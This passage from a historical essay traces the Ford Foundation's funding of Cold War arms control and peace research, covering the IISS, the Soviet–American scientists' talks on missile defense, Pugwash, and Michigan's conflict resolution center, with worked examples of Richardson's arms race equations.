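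The naval treaties between the world wars illustrate the problem. Japan accepted limits on its battleships in 1922, but by the mid-1930s its government wanted a different position in Asia and gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. Better inspection or a more exact definition of a battleship would not have kept Japan in.

Krepon finds that Bull's conclusions echo those of Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control*. The two books differ mainly in emphasis. Schelling's reasoning about first strikes largely doesn't depend on what the two governments are quarreling about. Bull's reasoning also requires asking whether both governments will still want a stable balance in ten years. That question is a particular problem for the continual corrections Jerome Wiesner wanted, since the governments would have to keep agreeing to them.

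Bull did not require states to be friends before they could agree on arms control, though critics might object that his conditions would be met only by states that get along too well to need it. The superpowers of 1961 were enemies, but both feared an accidental war, and that may have been enough for modest agreements. It is harder to say in advance which conditions are sufficient, and Schelling's approach has an advantage here because it gives officials something definite to do.

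Bull had fewer readers than Schelling and Halperin. Krepon attributes this to Bull's distance from Washington, competition from their much clearer book, and his habit of writing out rebuttals before reaching his own conclusions. Howard nevertheless considered Bull's book the institute's most important long-term influence from its early years, because it changed how academics, more than statesmen, thought about what states could and could not do. In 1965 Prime Minister Harold Wilson appointed Bull to head a new Foreign Office research unit on arms control and disarmament.

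### The grant of 1965

Howard recalled that Ford had offered the first three years' money as a trial. If the institute achieved something, Ford would be interested in giving more, and the institute would then become international. When Allin asked whether the impulse to become international had come from Ford, Howard said it had, but he added a little later that the founders had known they would "have to go international anyhow". The 1958 press release supports this later remark, since it opened membership to people from other countries, even though everyone on the founding council was from Britain.

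In its annual report for fiscal 1965, the Ford Foundation listed a further $550,000 for the institute's "research and internationalization of staff", conferences, publications, translations and library. The institute announced that it would recruit from the Commonwealth, the United States and Europe. Lester Pearson of Canada succeeded its first president, the former Labour prime minister Clement Attlee. The French sociologist Raymond Aron later became president, having agreed to serve only if he had no responsibilities.

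The report does not give the length of the grant, but the payments suggest three years. Ford began the fiscal year still owing the institute $17,500 from earlier support, and it paid out $200,500 during the year. If it paid the old debt first, the remaining $183,000 was almost exactly a third of the new grant.

The grant was small compared with the $12.5 million Harvard received that year, and it made up about 4 percent of what International Affairs awarded. But it was the program's largest new award under "Atlantic cooperation". Other grants under that heading went to the Atlantic Institute, to a documentation center attached to Jean Monnet's campaign for a united Europe, and to a plan for Greece and Turkey to cooperate on projects such as irrigation and selling vegetables. Stone's program apparently funded the study of weapons partly to hold the Western alliance together.

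### How dependent was it?

A reliable figure for Ford's share of the institute's income would require the institute's own accounts. The share must have been very high at the beginning, since Ford's first grant was meant to cover the first three years. The Rockefeller Foundation reportedly gave £3,500 in 1960 and £44,600 in 1964, together about $135,000. Ford's two grants, of $150,000 and $550,000, made up roughly five-sixths of the total value of these grants from the two American foundations. This calculation leaves out membership fees, sales and whatever Ford gave between its two grants, so it does not measure Ford's share of the institute's whole budget.

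Ford's money clearly affected the institute's membership and staff, because Ford paid specifically to make the institute international. Its effect on the subjects the institute studied is much less clear. Powerbase emphasizes that the moral questions about nuclear weapons, which had brought in the churchmen, soon disappeared from the program. Howard admitted in his memoirs that the institute could not keep up its promise to study both politics and morals. Powerbase describes this as unsurprising given the council, which included several senior officers, a director of an arms company and the chairman of its parent, Vickers. But churchmen sat on the same council, and nothing in Howard's account suggests that Ford wanted the subject dropped. Buchan's own interests explain the change at least as well. Still, a director who hoped for another grant had good reason to hold conferences on NATO, which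 was also what most worried his members.

The institute's other sources of income grew slowly. According to Powerbase, Ford gave it a further $1.4 million between 1959 and 1979, or about $70,000 a year. In 1979 the institute asked governments for money for the first time, to help it move to larger offices. In 1981 Ford contributed to a capital fund (Powerbase prints the sum as "$2.5", presumably millions) that would give the institute some income without further grant applications. The Mellon Foundation's *International Institute for Strategic Studies* (1985) records $450,000 for research over ten years, and the MacArthur Foundation gave $200,000 in the same year.

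More recently, in a profile carried by ICCT, a counterterrorism research center in The Hague, the institute has listed sales, corporate sponsorship, consultancy, donations and support from the countries that host its conferences as sources of income. Despite this variety, large foreign donors remained a problem. In 2016 Britain's Charity Commission announced an investigation into confidential funding from the government of Bahrain, which Powerbase puts at roughly $7.6 million a year from 2010. Newspapers had reported Ford's early support from the start.

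### European expertise or American ideas?

There is a case that Ford helped to create independent European expertise. After 1958, British and other European specialists had a place to meet officers and officials regularly, which they had hardly had before. Michael Palliser, a rising diplomat and an old friend of Howard's, made sure that promising young people from the Foreign Office came to the discussions. Participants at the Oxford conference discussed whether Europeans could rely on American protection, a question of Europe's own that was somewhat awkward for Washington. British officers had certainly thought about deterrence for themselves, though Howard went too far in claiming that Sir John Slessor, a retired air marshal on the council, wrote about it before anybody in America did. Bernard Brodie and his colleagues at Yale had published on it in 1946.

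However, many of the ideas the institute spread in its first years were American. Howard said the purpose of the first conference was to bring over the American experts to explain what they were doing and why. Paul Nitze supported Healey's group, as did Richard Leghorn, a former Pentagon planner and probably the same Leghorn who asked Mary Lasker for money after Sputnik. In *Arms Control and Peace Research*, Aron called classical arms control "a conception of American origin". Transatlantic Perspectives describes Ford's grants in Europe from the 1950s on as increasingly tailored to the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, and a British institute that discouraged neutralism suited that policy well.

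Critics can fairly add that Ford's money favored one part of the British debate. Howard praised Attlee as representing "the sane branch of the left", between conservatives who disapproved of the enterprise and people who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Advocates of abolition organized marches and published pamphlets, but no American foundation paid for them to have a research staff. The peace institutes that some European states later financed did not yet exist or were only starting. Noel-Baker could argue for disarmament in Bull's study group, but Bull alone wrote the book that came out of it.

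The founders did not need Ford to persuade them, which weakens this criticism. Healey was writing against neutralism two years before he asked Stone for money, and Buzzard and Slessor had spent their careers in the armed services. Ford made people who already broadly agreed with it much more influential than they would have been with £1,000. They also did more than repeat what they heard from America. Bull learned the subject on a Rockefeller tour and discussed it in London with Schelling and Wohlstetter, but he came away convinced that no technique could take the politics out of arms control.

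## The Soviet–American Disarmament Study

The institute in London mostly brought together specialists from allied countries. From 1963 Ford also paid for American scientists to discuss nuclear weapons with Soviet scientists. This was unofficial diplomacy, in which private citizens of rival states, often scientists, hold talks whose results reach their governments informally. The American side worked through a committee of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, whose members usually called the project the Soviet–American Disarmament Study, or SADS. Its best-known subject was missile defense, which the two governments limited by treaty in 1972. How much the talks influenced that treaty is still disputed.

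### Two years without a meeting

In 1961 Richard Leghorn, the former Pentagon planner, led the first attempt to organize joint study, and in 1962 Donald Brennan, guest editor of the *Daedalus* issue on arms control, led the second. Neither produced a meeting. In 1963 Paul Doty took over as chairman and Ford began funding the committee. Doty and the Soviet specialist Marshall Shulman spent June 3–8 in Moscow. The Soviet Academy of Sciences cooperated through Mikhail Millionshchikov, an engineer and one of its vice-presidents, according to the guide to the committee's papers from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

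The first joint session took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on June 7–20, 1964. It was off the record and dealt with international tension, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defense. A committee of professors could hardly have paid on its own for the hotel rooms, interpreting and travel that a two-week visit by a Soviet delegation required. Jeremy Stone, then a young arms control researcher, recalled in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Jeremy Stone (FAS), 1995* that the organizers offered him $1,000 to present a paper because they knew his subject was important and had nothing on it.

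Ford's money was not enough by itself. The committee had to abandon a session planned for January 1964, after Ford's support had begun. The political climate had also improved since Leghorn's attempt, because the two governments agreed in the summer of 1963 on the hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Ford's grant, Doty's trip, Millionshchikov's help and the test ban all came within about a year of one another, so it is hard to say with confidence which mattered most. The size of the grant is also unclear. The committee's files include budgets and regular reports to Ford, but the guide to them gives no sums.

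### Ford takes an inventory

In the week of Doty's trip to Moscow, Ford's staff were also trying to find out who in the United States was working on arms control. Eric Stevenson, a consultant to Ford's International Affairs program, exchanged letters about this with the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson (Meselson and Stevenson 1963). Stevenson wrote on June 5 that the program was updating its 1960 inventory of public and private research on arms control and disarmament. He asked what Meselson had worked on since June 1960, who had paid for it and how much, who else had taken part, and where Ford could get copies of the results. "Finally and most important", he asked for a list of the gaps in the field and Meselson's views on how to divide the work between private and government research.

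Meselson replied two days later that he had done no research on disarmament beyond helping to draft two public statements. He was about to spend two months at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and did not yet know enough to say what research the field needed. He offered to try again later in the summer.

The exchange shows that Ford's officers did more than wait for applications, though they learned little from it about gaps. They had made an inventory three years earlier, and they were writing even to a molecular biologist with a passing interest. They also wanted to know what the government was already paying for, presumably so that Ford could do something else or add to it. It is harder to tell what Ford did with the answers, and nothing in the letters connects the inventory with Doty's grant.

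### How the group worked

The committee's files contain records of nine meetings with the Soviets. After the 1964 session, the two sides did not meet again until December 1967, in Moscow. They then met in 1969, 1970, 1971, 1972 and 1974, and twice in 1975. (The historical note in the archive guide also lists a Moscow meeting on March 29, 1965, but the Americans were still preparing for a Moscow session in late April of that year, and it probably fell through.) Between the 1964 and 1967 sessions, the committee met Europeans in Cambridge and Bavaria and Indian scientists in New Delhi.

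Doty brought people with access to the American government. His December 1967 delegation included Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser; Franklin Long, a Cornell chemist on the president's science advisory committee; and Henry Kissinger, then a White House consultant. Jack Ruina and George Rathjens had both worked on weapons for the government.

Before that trip the group went to Washington for advice. On December 5, Morton Halperin, who had moved from Harvard to the Pentagon, and officials from the State Department and the arms control agency briefed them. Under Secretary of State Foy Kohler urged them to press the Soviets to begin official talks. He also advised them to avoid the word "freeze", which had acquired a bad reputation, and to find an interpreter outside the American embassy so they would have no formal link to it. The National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington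 Meeting* (1967) also lists Soviet weapons the officials were curious about. One was a missile that could travel partly in orbit, which looked to them like a first-strike weapon, perhaps for use against airfields. In Moscow three weeks later, Rathjens asked about this missile and gave the same interpretation.

The Soviet government took an interest too. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies the men who sat silently at the back of the room, including a first deputy defense minister, a general who handled disarmament for the General Staff, a deputy chairman of the commission that ran the arms industry, a Foreign Ministry official and a KGB colonel. Aleksandr Shchukin, an active participant, was a lieutenant general and a deputy chief of the same commission. He later joined the Soviet delegation to the official arms talks.

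The physicist Richard Garwin, who attended later meetings, remembered that sometimes all the Soviets left and the Americans went on talking among themselves. Their hosts assured them that no word would be missed, which they took to mean that someone was recording them, according to Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025). After Kissinger became President Nixon's national security adviser, Garwin used to talk with him in his office before going to Moscow. The meetings were thus unofficial mainly in the sense that neither government had to stand by what anyone said.

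### Why a defense could lead to more missiles

In the 1960s the Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles, and the United States was developing one of its own. The American scientists in the group shared Schelling's worry that such a system could tempt a country to strike first, and they also thought it would make both countries build more missiles.

Suppose a country believes that to deter an attack, it must be able to land 20 warheads on their targets in retaliation. (The numbers here are invented.) If the enemy has no defense, the country needs 20 warheads that survive the enemy's first strike. If the enemy can shoot down half of them, the country needs 40, and if the enemy can shoot down 80 percent, it needs 100. But nobody can test a defense in a real nuclear war, so planners may know only that it will stop between 20 and 80 percent. Cautious planners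 will prepare for 80 percent and keep 100 surviving warheads. If war comes and the defense stops only 20 percent, 80 warheads get through, four times as many as if the enemy had never built the defense.

The enemy's planners see the larger force and can't be sure that it is only for retaliation, so they add to their own. At the 1967 meeting, Doty described this as a spiral in which "as each side develops more powerful systems everybody has less security". According to Rathjens, the process had already begun. He told the Soviets that the United States was putting several warheads on each of its new missiles because of the Soviet defenses, and might be overreacting.

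### The first Soviet answer

Ruina argued for a ban on missile defenses in 1964, and the Soviet scientists rejected it. Millionshchikov later recalled that they had not even thought the proposal worth analyzing. He said that Soviet memories of the destruction in the Second World War were too vivid, and that a ban on defenses alone was a proposition "we could not put to our own public, let alone to ourselves". The Soviets wanted to limit offensive missiles at the same time.

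The session in Cambridge that June did not change everyone's mind. According to Stone, one Soviet participant was a general and historian, evidently Nikolai Talensky. In October 1964 Talensky published an article in a Moscow journal that supported missile defenses as protection against aggression.

By December 1967 the Americans had changed their position. In a memorandum for the Moscow meeting, Wiesner acknowledged that Americans had previously proposed banning defenses and that the Soviets preferred to consider offense and defense together. He now agreed that this was "the practical problem". The National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), which reproduces the American record of the three-day meeting, shows one Soviet speaker after another welcoming the change.

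The Soviet participants still had objections. Anatoly Blagonravov, an engineer, thought that both countries would keep improving the range, accuracy and reliability of their missiles whether or not anyone built missile defenses, though he conceded that defenses could affect how many missiles they built. Shchukin also denied that the defenses had caused the Americans to develop multiple warheads. When the Americans proposed keeping defenses "thin", he replied that a defense too weak to affect the balance would be a cobweb, of no use against a missile attack. He added that if one superpower built a defense against a third country, such as China, the other could not be sure of its purpose.

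Wiesner thought the case against missile defenses depended on how many missiles each side kept. He could imagine an agreement if both countries kept thousands of missiles and very small defenses. If neither had any missiles, a defense might be good, since it could stop the few that a cheating country might have hidden. But he favored cutting each side to a minimum deterrent of perhaps 100 or 200 missiles, and at that level a defense would be extremely unsettling because it might stop most of the retaliation. A country that hoped for deep cuts therefore had the most reason to ban defenses first.

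The Americans learned less about Soviet plans than they had hoped. Doty said the United States had disclosed the size of its force, about 2,200 missiles and bombers, and asked at what level the Soviet Union would stop building. Millionshchikov answered with remarks about confidence between nations. When someone asked him how to keep defenses thin, he said, "our information is also too thin." The participants spent most of the second day on the Vietnam War, which the Soviets treated as the main obstacle to trust. They also discussed inspections under the planned nuclear nonproliferation treaty.

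The meeting ended with a list of questions for further study but no proposals. Millionshchikov said it would be premature to take them to his government, because if he recommended them to one of its leaders, he would be examined like a student and would not know the answers. He may have been more cautious than usual because a deputy defense minister was sitting behind him.

### From the talks to the treaty

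Official arms talks began in late 1969. The 1972 treaty allowed each country two small missile defense sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, and in 1974 the two countries reduced this to one site each. The treaty was part of a package that also limited some offensive missiles, so the Soviets got the link between offense and defense they had wanted since 1964, and the Americans got strict limits on defenses.

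Evangelista makes the fullest case that scientists helped bring this about in *Unarmed Forces*, a history of the peace movements and scientists who tried to influence Soviet policy. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a later case study of the treaty, Rani breaks Evangelista's argument into four steps: American scientists came to fear missile defenses, they convinced influential Soviet scientists, those scientists told their leaders, and the leaders agreed to limits for that reason.

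The first step is well established. The main evidence for the second concerns the head of the Soviet delegation, evidently Millionshchikov. He was deeply skeptical of the American argument in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, according to two American scientists who met him before and after the change. The record of December 1967 complicates this account slightly. By then Millionshchikov was certainly willing to discuss limiting defenses, but he presented the progress as a shift by the Americans and did not say he had been wrong. He may have accepted the reasoning in private before he could say so in front of officials.

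The third step relies on the scientists' opportunity to advise Soviet leaders. They knew people at the top of the government, and officials followed their meetings closely, but there is hardly any direct evidence of what advice they gave. Rani rightly points out that Soviet secrecy would have hidden such advice if it existed. The fourth step is even weaker. Soviet leaders did eventually give the American reason for limiting defenses, but they could have done this because it was useful in negotiating with Americans.

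They could also have heard the argument from American officials. In January 1964, five months before the first session of Doty's group, William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had lunch with the Soviet diplomat Anatoly Dobrynin and suggested that both countries give up large missile defenses, which he thought would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin 2021) quotes this story from Dobrynin's memoirs. President Johnson pressed Moscow for an agreement during his last two years in office. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, Soviet leaders delayed by linking the matter to Vietnam and the Middle East, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 stopped the talks just before they were to be announced. Even the American scientists' new position in 1967 was not entirely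 their own, since Wiesner told the Soviets that the American government was already willing to discuss offense and defense together.

Cost and technology may also explain the agreement. If Soviet leaders had concluded by 1969 that missile defenses would not work, they gave up almost nothing by limiting them and gained an agreement they wanted anyway. Rani finds this about as likely as Evangelista's view that they still had hopes for the technology and needed the scientists' argument to give it up. On the American side, Kienenger emphasizes in *Diverting the Arms Race* that the Vietnam War and other commitments had left too little money for an all-out arms race, and that Nixon and Kissinger were counting on multiple warheads to restore American superiority. They could support limits on defenses without agreeing with Wiesner about minimum deterrence.

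Rani still calls the treaty a big win for unofficial diplomacy, but this is too generous, because there is about an even chance that the scientists made no difference. There is better support for the more modest claim that the talks gave a small group of well-placed Soviets several years to hear an unfamiliar argument from people they had come to know, object to it, and see the Americans accept part of their objection. When the official negotiations began, some of the people on both sides had already discussed the subject. This probably made an agreement easier, but no one has shown that the governments would have failed to reach one without it.

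Some of the participants believed the talks had mattered. After President Reagan proposed a new missile defense in March 1983, a group of Soviet scientists wrote an open letter to their American colleagues. They recalled the discussions that had led to the 1972 treaty and asked, in the physicist Frank von Hippel's paraphrase, whether the Americans had changed their minds. The letter is good evidence that Soviet scientists remembered the argument and found it useful, though they had an obvious interest in crediting scientists.

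The treaty's later history supports both the American argument and Blagonravov's objection to it. The Soviets kept a defense of 100 interceptors around Moscow, and even this small defense attracted more warheads. American war plans included massive nuclear strikes on it as an opening move, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). But limiting defenses did not stop the offensive buildup. The Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 2,000 strategic warheads in 1972 to 12,000 in 1990, according to *Myths About Missile Defense and the Arms Race* from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group. Heritage also blames the treaty for the buildup, which is hard to accept because the United States was already developing multiple warheads before the treaty. Still, the figures show that missile defense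 was only one of the things driving the arms race.

### Pugwash and its first patron

The Pugwash conferences had brought together scientists from many countries since 1957, and Doty's group depended on them from the start. Before the first conference, American and Soviet scientists had almost no chance to talk about nuclear weapons, and Rani argues that the smaller meetings were possible only because Pugwash had introduced the participants. In the mid-1960s the American committee left the dialogue with the Soviets to Pugwash for a time, because Soviet scientists could attend its conferences more easily. The December 1967 meeting took place under the auspices of the Soviet Pugwash group.

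The two also covered some of the same subjects. In February 1969, Feld wrote to the American Academy's Pugwash committees proposing that the next conference discuss a freeze on offensive and defensive missiles (Feld 1969, *Nineteenth Conference, Sochi, USSR, 1969 February-1971 January*). That conference met in Sochi in October, and Doty's group held talks in Moscow the day after it closed.

Doty's group had the advantage of being smaller and more private than Pugwash. Pugwash conferences had to accommodate delegates from many countries, while Doty's group could spend three days on American and Soviet concerns. Even so, Ruina thought the 17 active participants in 1967 were too many, and wanted a few people who could work things out on a blackboard. The Soviet chemist Aleksandr Vinogradov complained at the same meeting that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal. Kubbig (1998),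 a German study, is more favorable and describes the Pugwash scientists as icebreakers during the Cold War and the Vietnam War, but acknowledges that their achievements were limited.

Pugwash also began with a very different patron, the Cleveland industrialist Cyrus Eaton. He was the only funder of the first two conferences, and his office staff typed the papers, recorded the discussions and mailed the proceedings to heads of government. The organizers did without him at Baden, Austria, in 1959, and the conference was poorly organized. But Eaton liked to publicize his friendship with Khrushchev in the newspapers. He attended almost every conference and insisted on giving one of the closing speeches in Vienna.

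*Patronage Impossible* (Sachse 2020) describes how this ended. In September 1960 a news agency quoted Eaton as saying that "his" conference would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Three American scientists replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Eaton had never decided what the conferences discussed, would pay for no more of them, and could attend future ones only as a guest. They had no evidence that he had changed anyone's conclusions, but they feared that Americans would take them for his puppets and that their own government would stop listening to them.

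Doty's group did not have this problem with Ford. The foundation asked for reports, but it did not send its president to make speeches, and nobody in Washington suspected it of sympathy for Khrushchev. In September 1968 Long wrote to the physicist Bernard Feld about a request for Ford to support Pugwash too, so by then colleagues of the scientists who had rejected Eaton's help were hoping for money from Ford.

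### Why Bundy trusted this group

McGeorge Bundy, who became Ford's president in 1966, had no part in the foundation's first grant to the group. In 1963 he was Kennedy's national security adviser, and in that job he had opposed informal contacts between American and Soviet scientists when the physicist Leo Szilard proposed them. Under Bundy, Ford extended Doty's grant several times, and it expired after the last meeting in August 1975. By then Ford was also paying for Doty's new center at Harvard.

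Szilard's plan was not very different on paper. In September 1960 he and Foster corresponded about informal discussions between American and Soviet scientists, to be arranged with the Soviet Academy (Szilard and Foster 1960). Szilard said that others would make the arrangements and that he would suggest they keep Foster informed. Foster, then a business executive, later ran the arms control agency and had lunch with Dobrynin.

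Bundy's reasons for treating the two differently have to be inferred. His job had changed. A national security adviser has to worry that private citizens will confuse the other side about what the president wants, while the head of a foundation can fund work that governments find awkward. The test ban had also shown that agreements with Moscow were possible. But the people involved probably mattered most. Szilard preferred to act on his own ideas. Bundy knew Doty, Wiesner and Kissinger from Harvard, the arms control seminar and the White House, and he could expect them to consult officials before leaving for Moscow and to keep quiet afterward.

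If this is right, Ford trusted go-betweens whom the government already trusted. Doty told the Soviets in 1967 that his group's views on the strategic balance were close to the administration's, and no American participant spoke for those who wanted unilateral disarmament. A Soviet scientist could have come away with a poor idea of the range of American opinion, although Long did warn that he and his colleagues were an unrepresentative minority. But their closeness to Washington was an advantage in seeking limits on missile defenses, because the Soviets had some reason to think that what these men proposed might become American policy.

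## Peace and conflict research: what Ford funded and what it did not

The American scientists who met the Soviets with Ford funding mostly accepted nuclear deterrence and wanted to make it safer. Another group of American scholars, centered on the University of Michigan, thought war itself was the problem. Their field, peace research, is the study of the causes of conflict and the conditions of peace, and it is often critical of deterrence. It took shape in the mid-1950s, a little before the Harvard–MIT arms control circle, and used some of the same mathematics. Ford was among the peace researchers' largest supporters, but their main American center closed in 1971, two years before Ford set up its program on arms control.

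### A year at Stanford

Ford first helped the field more or less by accident, through its Behavioral Sciences Program. Bernard Berelson, an expert on public opinion, ran the program from 1951 until it closed in 1957. According to Empire ADC's archive guide, *Ford Foundation records, Behavioral Sciences Division, Office Files of Bernard Berelson, 1951-1966*, the program made 218 grants worth nearly $24 million.

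The psychologist Donald Marquis, who planned the program, avoided the name "social science" because people associated it with social reform and socialism. Hauptmann explains in *The Constitution of Behavioralism* (2009) that Marquis wanted scholars to work like physicians, who diagnose particular malfunctions and have no plan for rebuilding society. The program paid for mathematical training and for research that crossed disciplines. It gave few large grants to political scientists, whom its officers considered less scientifically advanced than psychologists and sociologists. It also gave universities money they had not asked for. Berkeley received $300,000 in 1950 and did not start spending it for eight years.

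The program also set up the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, at Stanford, where scholars could spend a year thinking and talking. The first group, in 1954–55, included Kenneth Boulding, a Quaker economist from Michigan, and Herbert Kelman, a young social psychologist. It also included Anatol Rapoport, a Russian-born mathematical biologist who wanted to leave the University of Chicago because of anticommunist investigations. A junior scholar, Stephen Richardson, had brought microfilms of work by his father, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, who had applied mathematics to arms races and wars. According to Kerman's *Kenneth Boulding and the Peace Research Movement*, Boulding later called those who had read the microfilms the "Early Church" of peace research.

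Kelman had helped start a small newsletter about research on preventing war, and he proposed turning it into a journal. Boulding and Rapoport agreed. The Ford program had brought together several people who wanted to abolish war, even though it was meant to avoid reform. Nothing suggests that Ford's officers had planned the journal.

### The journal and the center

The founders based the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* at Michigan, where Boulding already taught and Rapoport was about to start. *The Making of a “Science of War and Peace”* (2006), by the historian Tomas Rangil, describes how they paid for it. Boulding obtained $4,800 from a university fund in 1955, assembled an editorial board and sent an outline to foundations. The small Hopkins Foundation paid for the first year. James Pollock, who chaired Michigan's political science department, thought the journal would intrude on his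 field, so the journalism department sponsored it instead.

The first issue came out in March 1957. By the end of the year, while Berkeley was still deciding how to use its $300,000, the editors had no money for a fourth issue and decided to give up. As they were leaving Boulding's office, a woman telephoned to offer the last thousand dollars of her small foundation.

Soon afterward another donor, who had inherited a million dollars, gave Michigan $65,000 for a research center. The university's regents approved the Center for Research on Conflict Resolution in June 1959. The gift was to last three years, after which the university would pay a full-time assistant director and half the director's salary. The center had to find money elsewhere for secretaries, supplies and research.

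### Richardson's arms race

Richardson's equations were part of what excited the Stanford group. Let x and y be two countries' yearly military spending. In a version with yearly steps, the equations are:

change in x = ky − ax + g

change in y = lx − by + h

The first term represents fear, because a country increases its arms spending more when its rival spends more, and k and l measure how strongly each country reacts. The second term is the burden of a country's own spending, which slows further increases at a rate of a or b. The last term, g or h, is a standing grievance that would make a country arm even if its rival had no weapons.

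In an invented example, two identical countries each spend $20 billion a year and each has a grievance worth $10 billion. If the reaction rate is 0.25 and the burden rate is 0.5, fear adds $5 billion in the first year, the burden subtracts $10 billion, and the grievance adds $10 billion, so each country spends $25 billion the next year. The second column of the table continues this calculation, and the third repeats it with the two rates swapped.

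| Year | Reaction 0.25, burden 0.5 | Reaction 0.5, burden 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 1 | $25 billion | $35 billion |
| 2 | $28.8 billion | $53.8 billion |
| 3 | $31.6 billion | $77.2 billion |
| 4 | $33.7 billion | $106.5 billion |

Spending levels off at $40 billion when burdens are strong and reactions are weak, because at that level fear and grievance add $20 billion a year and the burden subtracts the same amount. It never levels off if reactions are strong and burdens are weak.

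When the countries differ, the race settles if the product of their burden rates (ab) is larger than the product of their reaction rates (kl). Suppose both burden rates are 0.3, which gives a product of 0.09. If one country reacts at a rate of 0.6 and the other at only 0.1, the product of the reaction rates is 0.06, and the race settles even though the first country reacts strongly. If the second country's rate rises to 0.2, the product is 0.12 and the race runs away. No one can tell whether a race is dangerous by studying only one of the governments. This was a large part of the model's appeal to Boulding, who wanted scholars to view the whole international system from outside.

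The equations also allow for disarmament. If the excitable countries in the third column felt goodwill instead of grievance, g and h would be negative, say minus $10 billion each. If each country then started at $44 billion, its spending would rise to $45 billion and keep climbing, but if each started at $36 billion, its spending would fall to $35 billion, then to $33.75 billion, and eventually to nothing. Strong reactions can therefore drive spending down as well as up, once spending is low enough and the two sides are on good terms.

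Schelling's model of false alarms works in much the same way. But Schelling cared about what particular weapons could do, and Richardson's equations leave this out. In them, a billion dollars spent on burying missiles counts the same as a billion spent on missiles accurate enough to destroy the enemy's. A strategist would call this a fatal omission. A peace researcher could answer that frightened governments often react to the size of the enemy's effort. George Rathjens told the Soviets that America's multiple warheads might be such a reaction.

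The equations also treat the reaction rates as fixed, although a new government or a treaty can change them. The rates are hard to measure because military budgets rise for domestic reasons too. The model is better for explaining how an arms race could escalate out of control even if neither government wants it to than for predicting whether a given race will.

### Games, hostility and distance

Rapoport's best-known work was on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or to betray the other. In the version Tomas Rangil gives, each player gains 5 points if both cooperate and loses 5 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gains 10 and the other loses 10. Whatever the other player does, a player scores 5 points more by betraying. But if both players reason this way, each loses 5 points, when each would have gained 5 if both had cooperated.

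Rapoport proposed that each player should assume the other is similar and will reach the same conclusion. Both would then either gain 5 or lose 5, so cooperation is better. But one player's decision does not cause the other's, and a government that cooperates with a rival that does not loses 10. Rapoport found a stronger case for cooperation in his experiments at Michigan, where rivals did cooperate when they played the game repeatedly. A player who expects another round has a reason to cooperate even with an untrustworthy opponent, because that opponent can retaliate next time.

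The psychologists in the group studied hostility more directly. Kelman wanted to measure people's attitudes toward their own nation and how those attitudes changed. The *Journal* printed studies of the public's readiness for war and of how leaders decide under stress. Kerman reports that hawkish players in one experimental game tended to be cautious and conservative, but not especially aggressive or deceitful. J. David Singer, a political scientist at the center, directed a statistical study of the wars between 1815 and 1945.

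Boulding based his theory of national defense on the economics of competing firms. A country is strongest at home and loses strength with distance, much as a firm pays more to ship its goods farther. He thought long-range missiles had reduced this loss so much that no country could protect its territory any longer. He concluded that the sovereign state was obsolete, whereas RAND's bomber study had used the cost of distance to choose better bases.

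The two fields had ties to each other. Boulding had recommended Schelling's first article on bargaining for publication, and Schelling wrote for the *Journal*'s first volume. After a conference at Michigan in October 1959, however, Schelling told the group that he might not share its spirit, because he thought a constructive use of military policy could serve peace. Boulding thought everyone now wanted to keep war to a minimum but disagreed about whether it was a tolerable cost.

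### What Ford paid for

Kerman names Ford and the Carnegie Corporation as the Michigan center's two largest supporters. The amounts come mainly from Browning's *The Tensions of Conflict Resolution*, an October 1968 article in Michigan's student newspaper. In 1961 Ford gave the university an institutional grant of $3 million, probably part of the $21 million that Philanthropy Roundtable says Ford allotted that year for programs at Michigan, Yale, Princeton and other universities. The center received $170,000 of the $3 million, a little under 6 percent. From a later Ford grant of $4 million it received $150,000, just under 4 percent. Ford also gave the psychologist Irwin Katz $98,000 for the center's race relations research with Tuskegee Institute, a historically Black college in Alabama.

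These sums come to at most $418,000 in the center's first nine years, and almost a quarter of that was for the study of race relations. Harvard's Center for International Affairs received $515,000 from Ford in 1965–66 alone. The $418,000 excludes Ford's support for Boulding's annual faculty seminar, whose subject in the spring of 1956 was conflict, because Tomas Rangil gives no amount for it.

The way Ford gave the money probably mattered as much as the amount. Ford had made its grants directly to the institute in London, for purposes that the institute's director could plan around. At Michigan it gave the money to the university, and a faculty committee divided it. When the center's small share of the second grant became known in 1966, its assistant director, William Barth, complained to the dean, William Haber, that the faculty was not committed to the center. Haber tried to get the center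 more of Ford's money but obtained only an assurance that it could apply for part of $1.75 million that Ford had provided for comparative international studies. Robert Hefner, the center's director in 1968, said that people from the area studies institutes controlled that money too.

Singer blamed his own university for a division of Ford's funds that he called "intellectually reprehensible". Hefner thought the area institutes did better because they had close ties to particular departments. George Grassmuck, who had worked with the faculty committee, observed that the center had "a mission", which could bring it into conflict with other disciplines. Much as at Harvard, established professors divided the grant among themselves. Ford had not told them to neglect peace research, but it made that outcome likely by giving money for international studies in general and letting the faculty divide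 it.

### Did Ford refuse?

There is no clear record of Ford deliberately refusing to support peace research. Neither Kerman nor Browning mentions a rejected application to Ford, though Browning does report that ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, turned the center down in about 1967. The closest evidence of a refusal is Tomas Rangil's account of the outline that Boulding sent to foundations in the mid-1950s, but she does not name the foundations. Boulding may never have sent the outline to Ford. If he did, Ford evidently did not pay for the first issue. Tomas Rangil's later article, *Finding Patrons for Peace Psychology* (2012), returns to the movement's backers. The papers of Boulding and the center, at Michigan's Bentley Historical Library, may contain letters that settle the matter.

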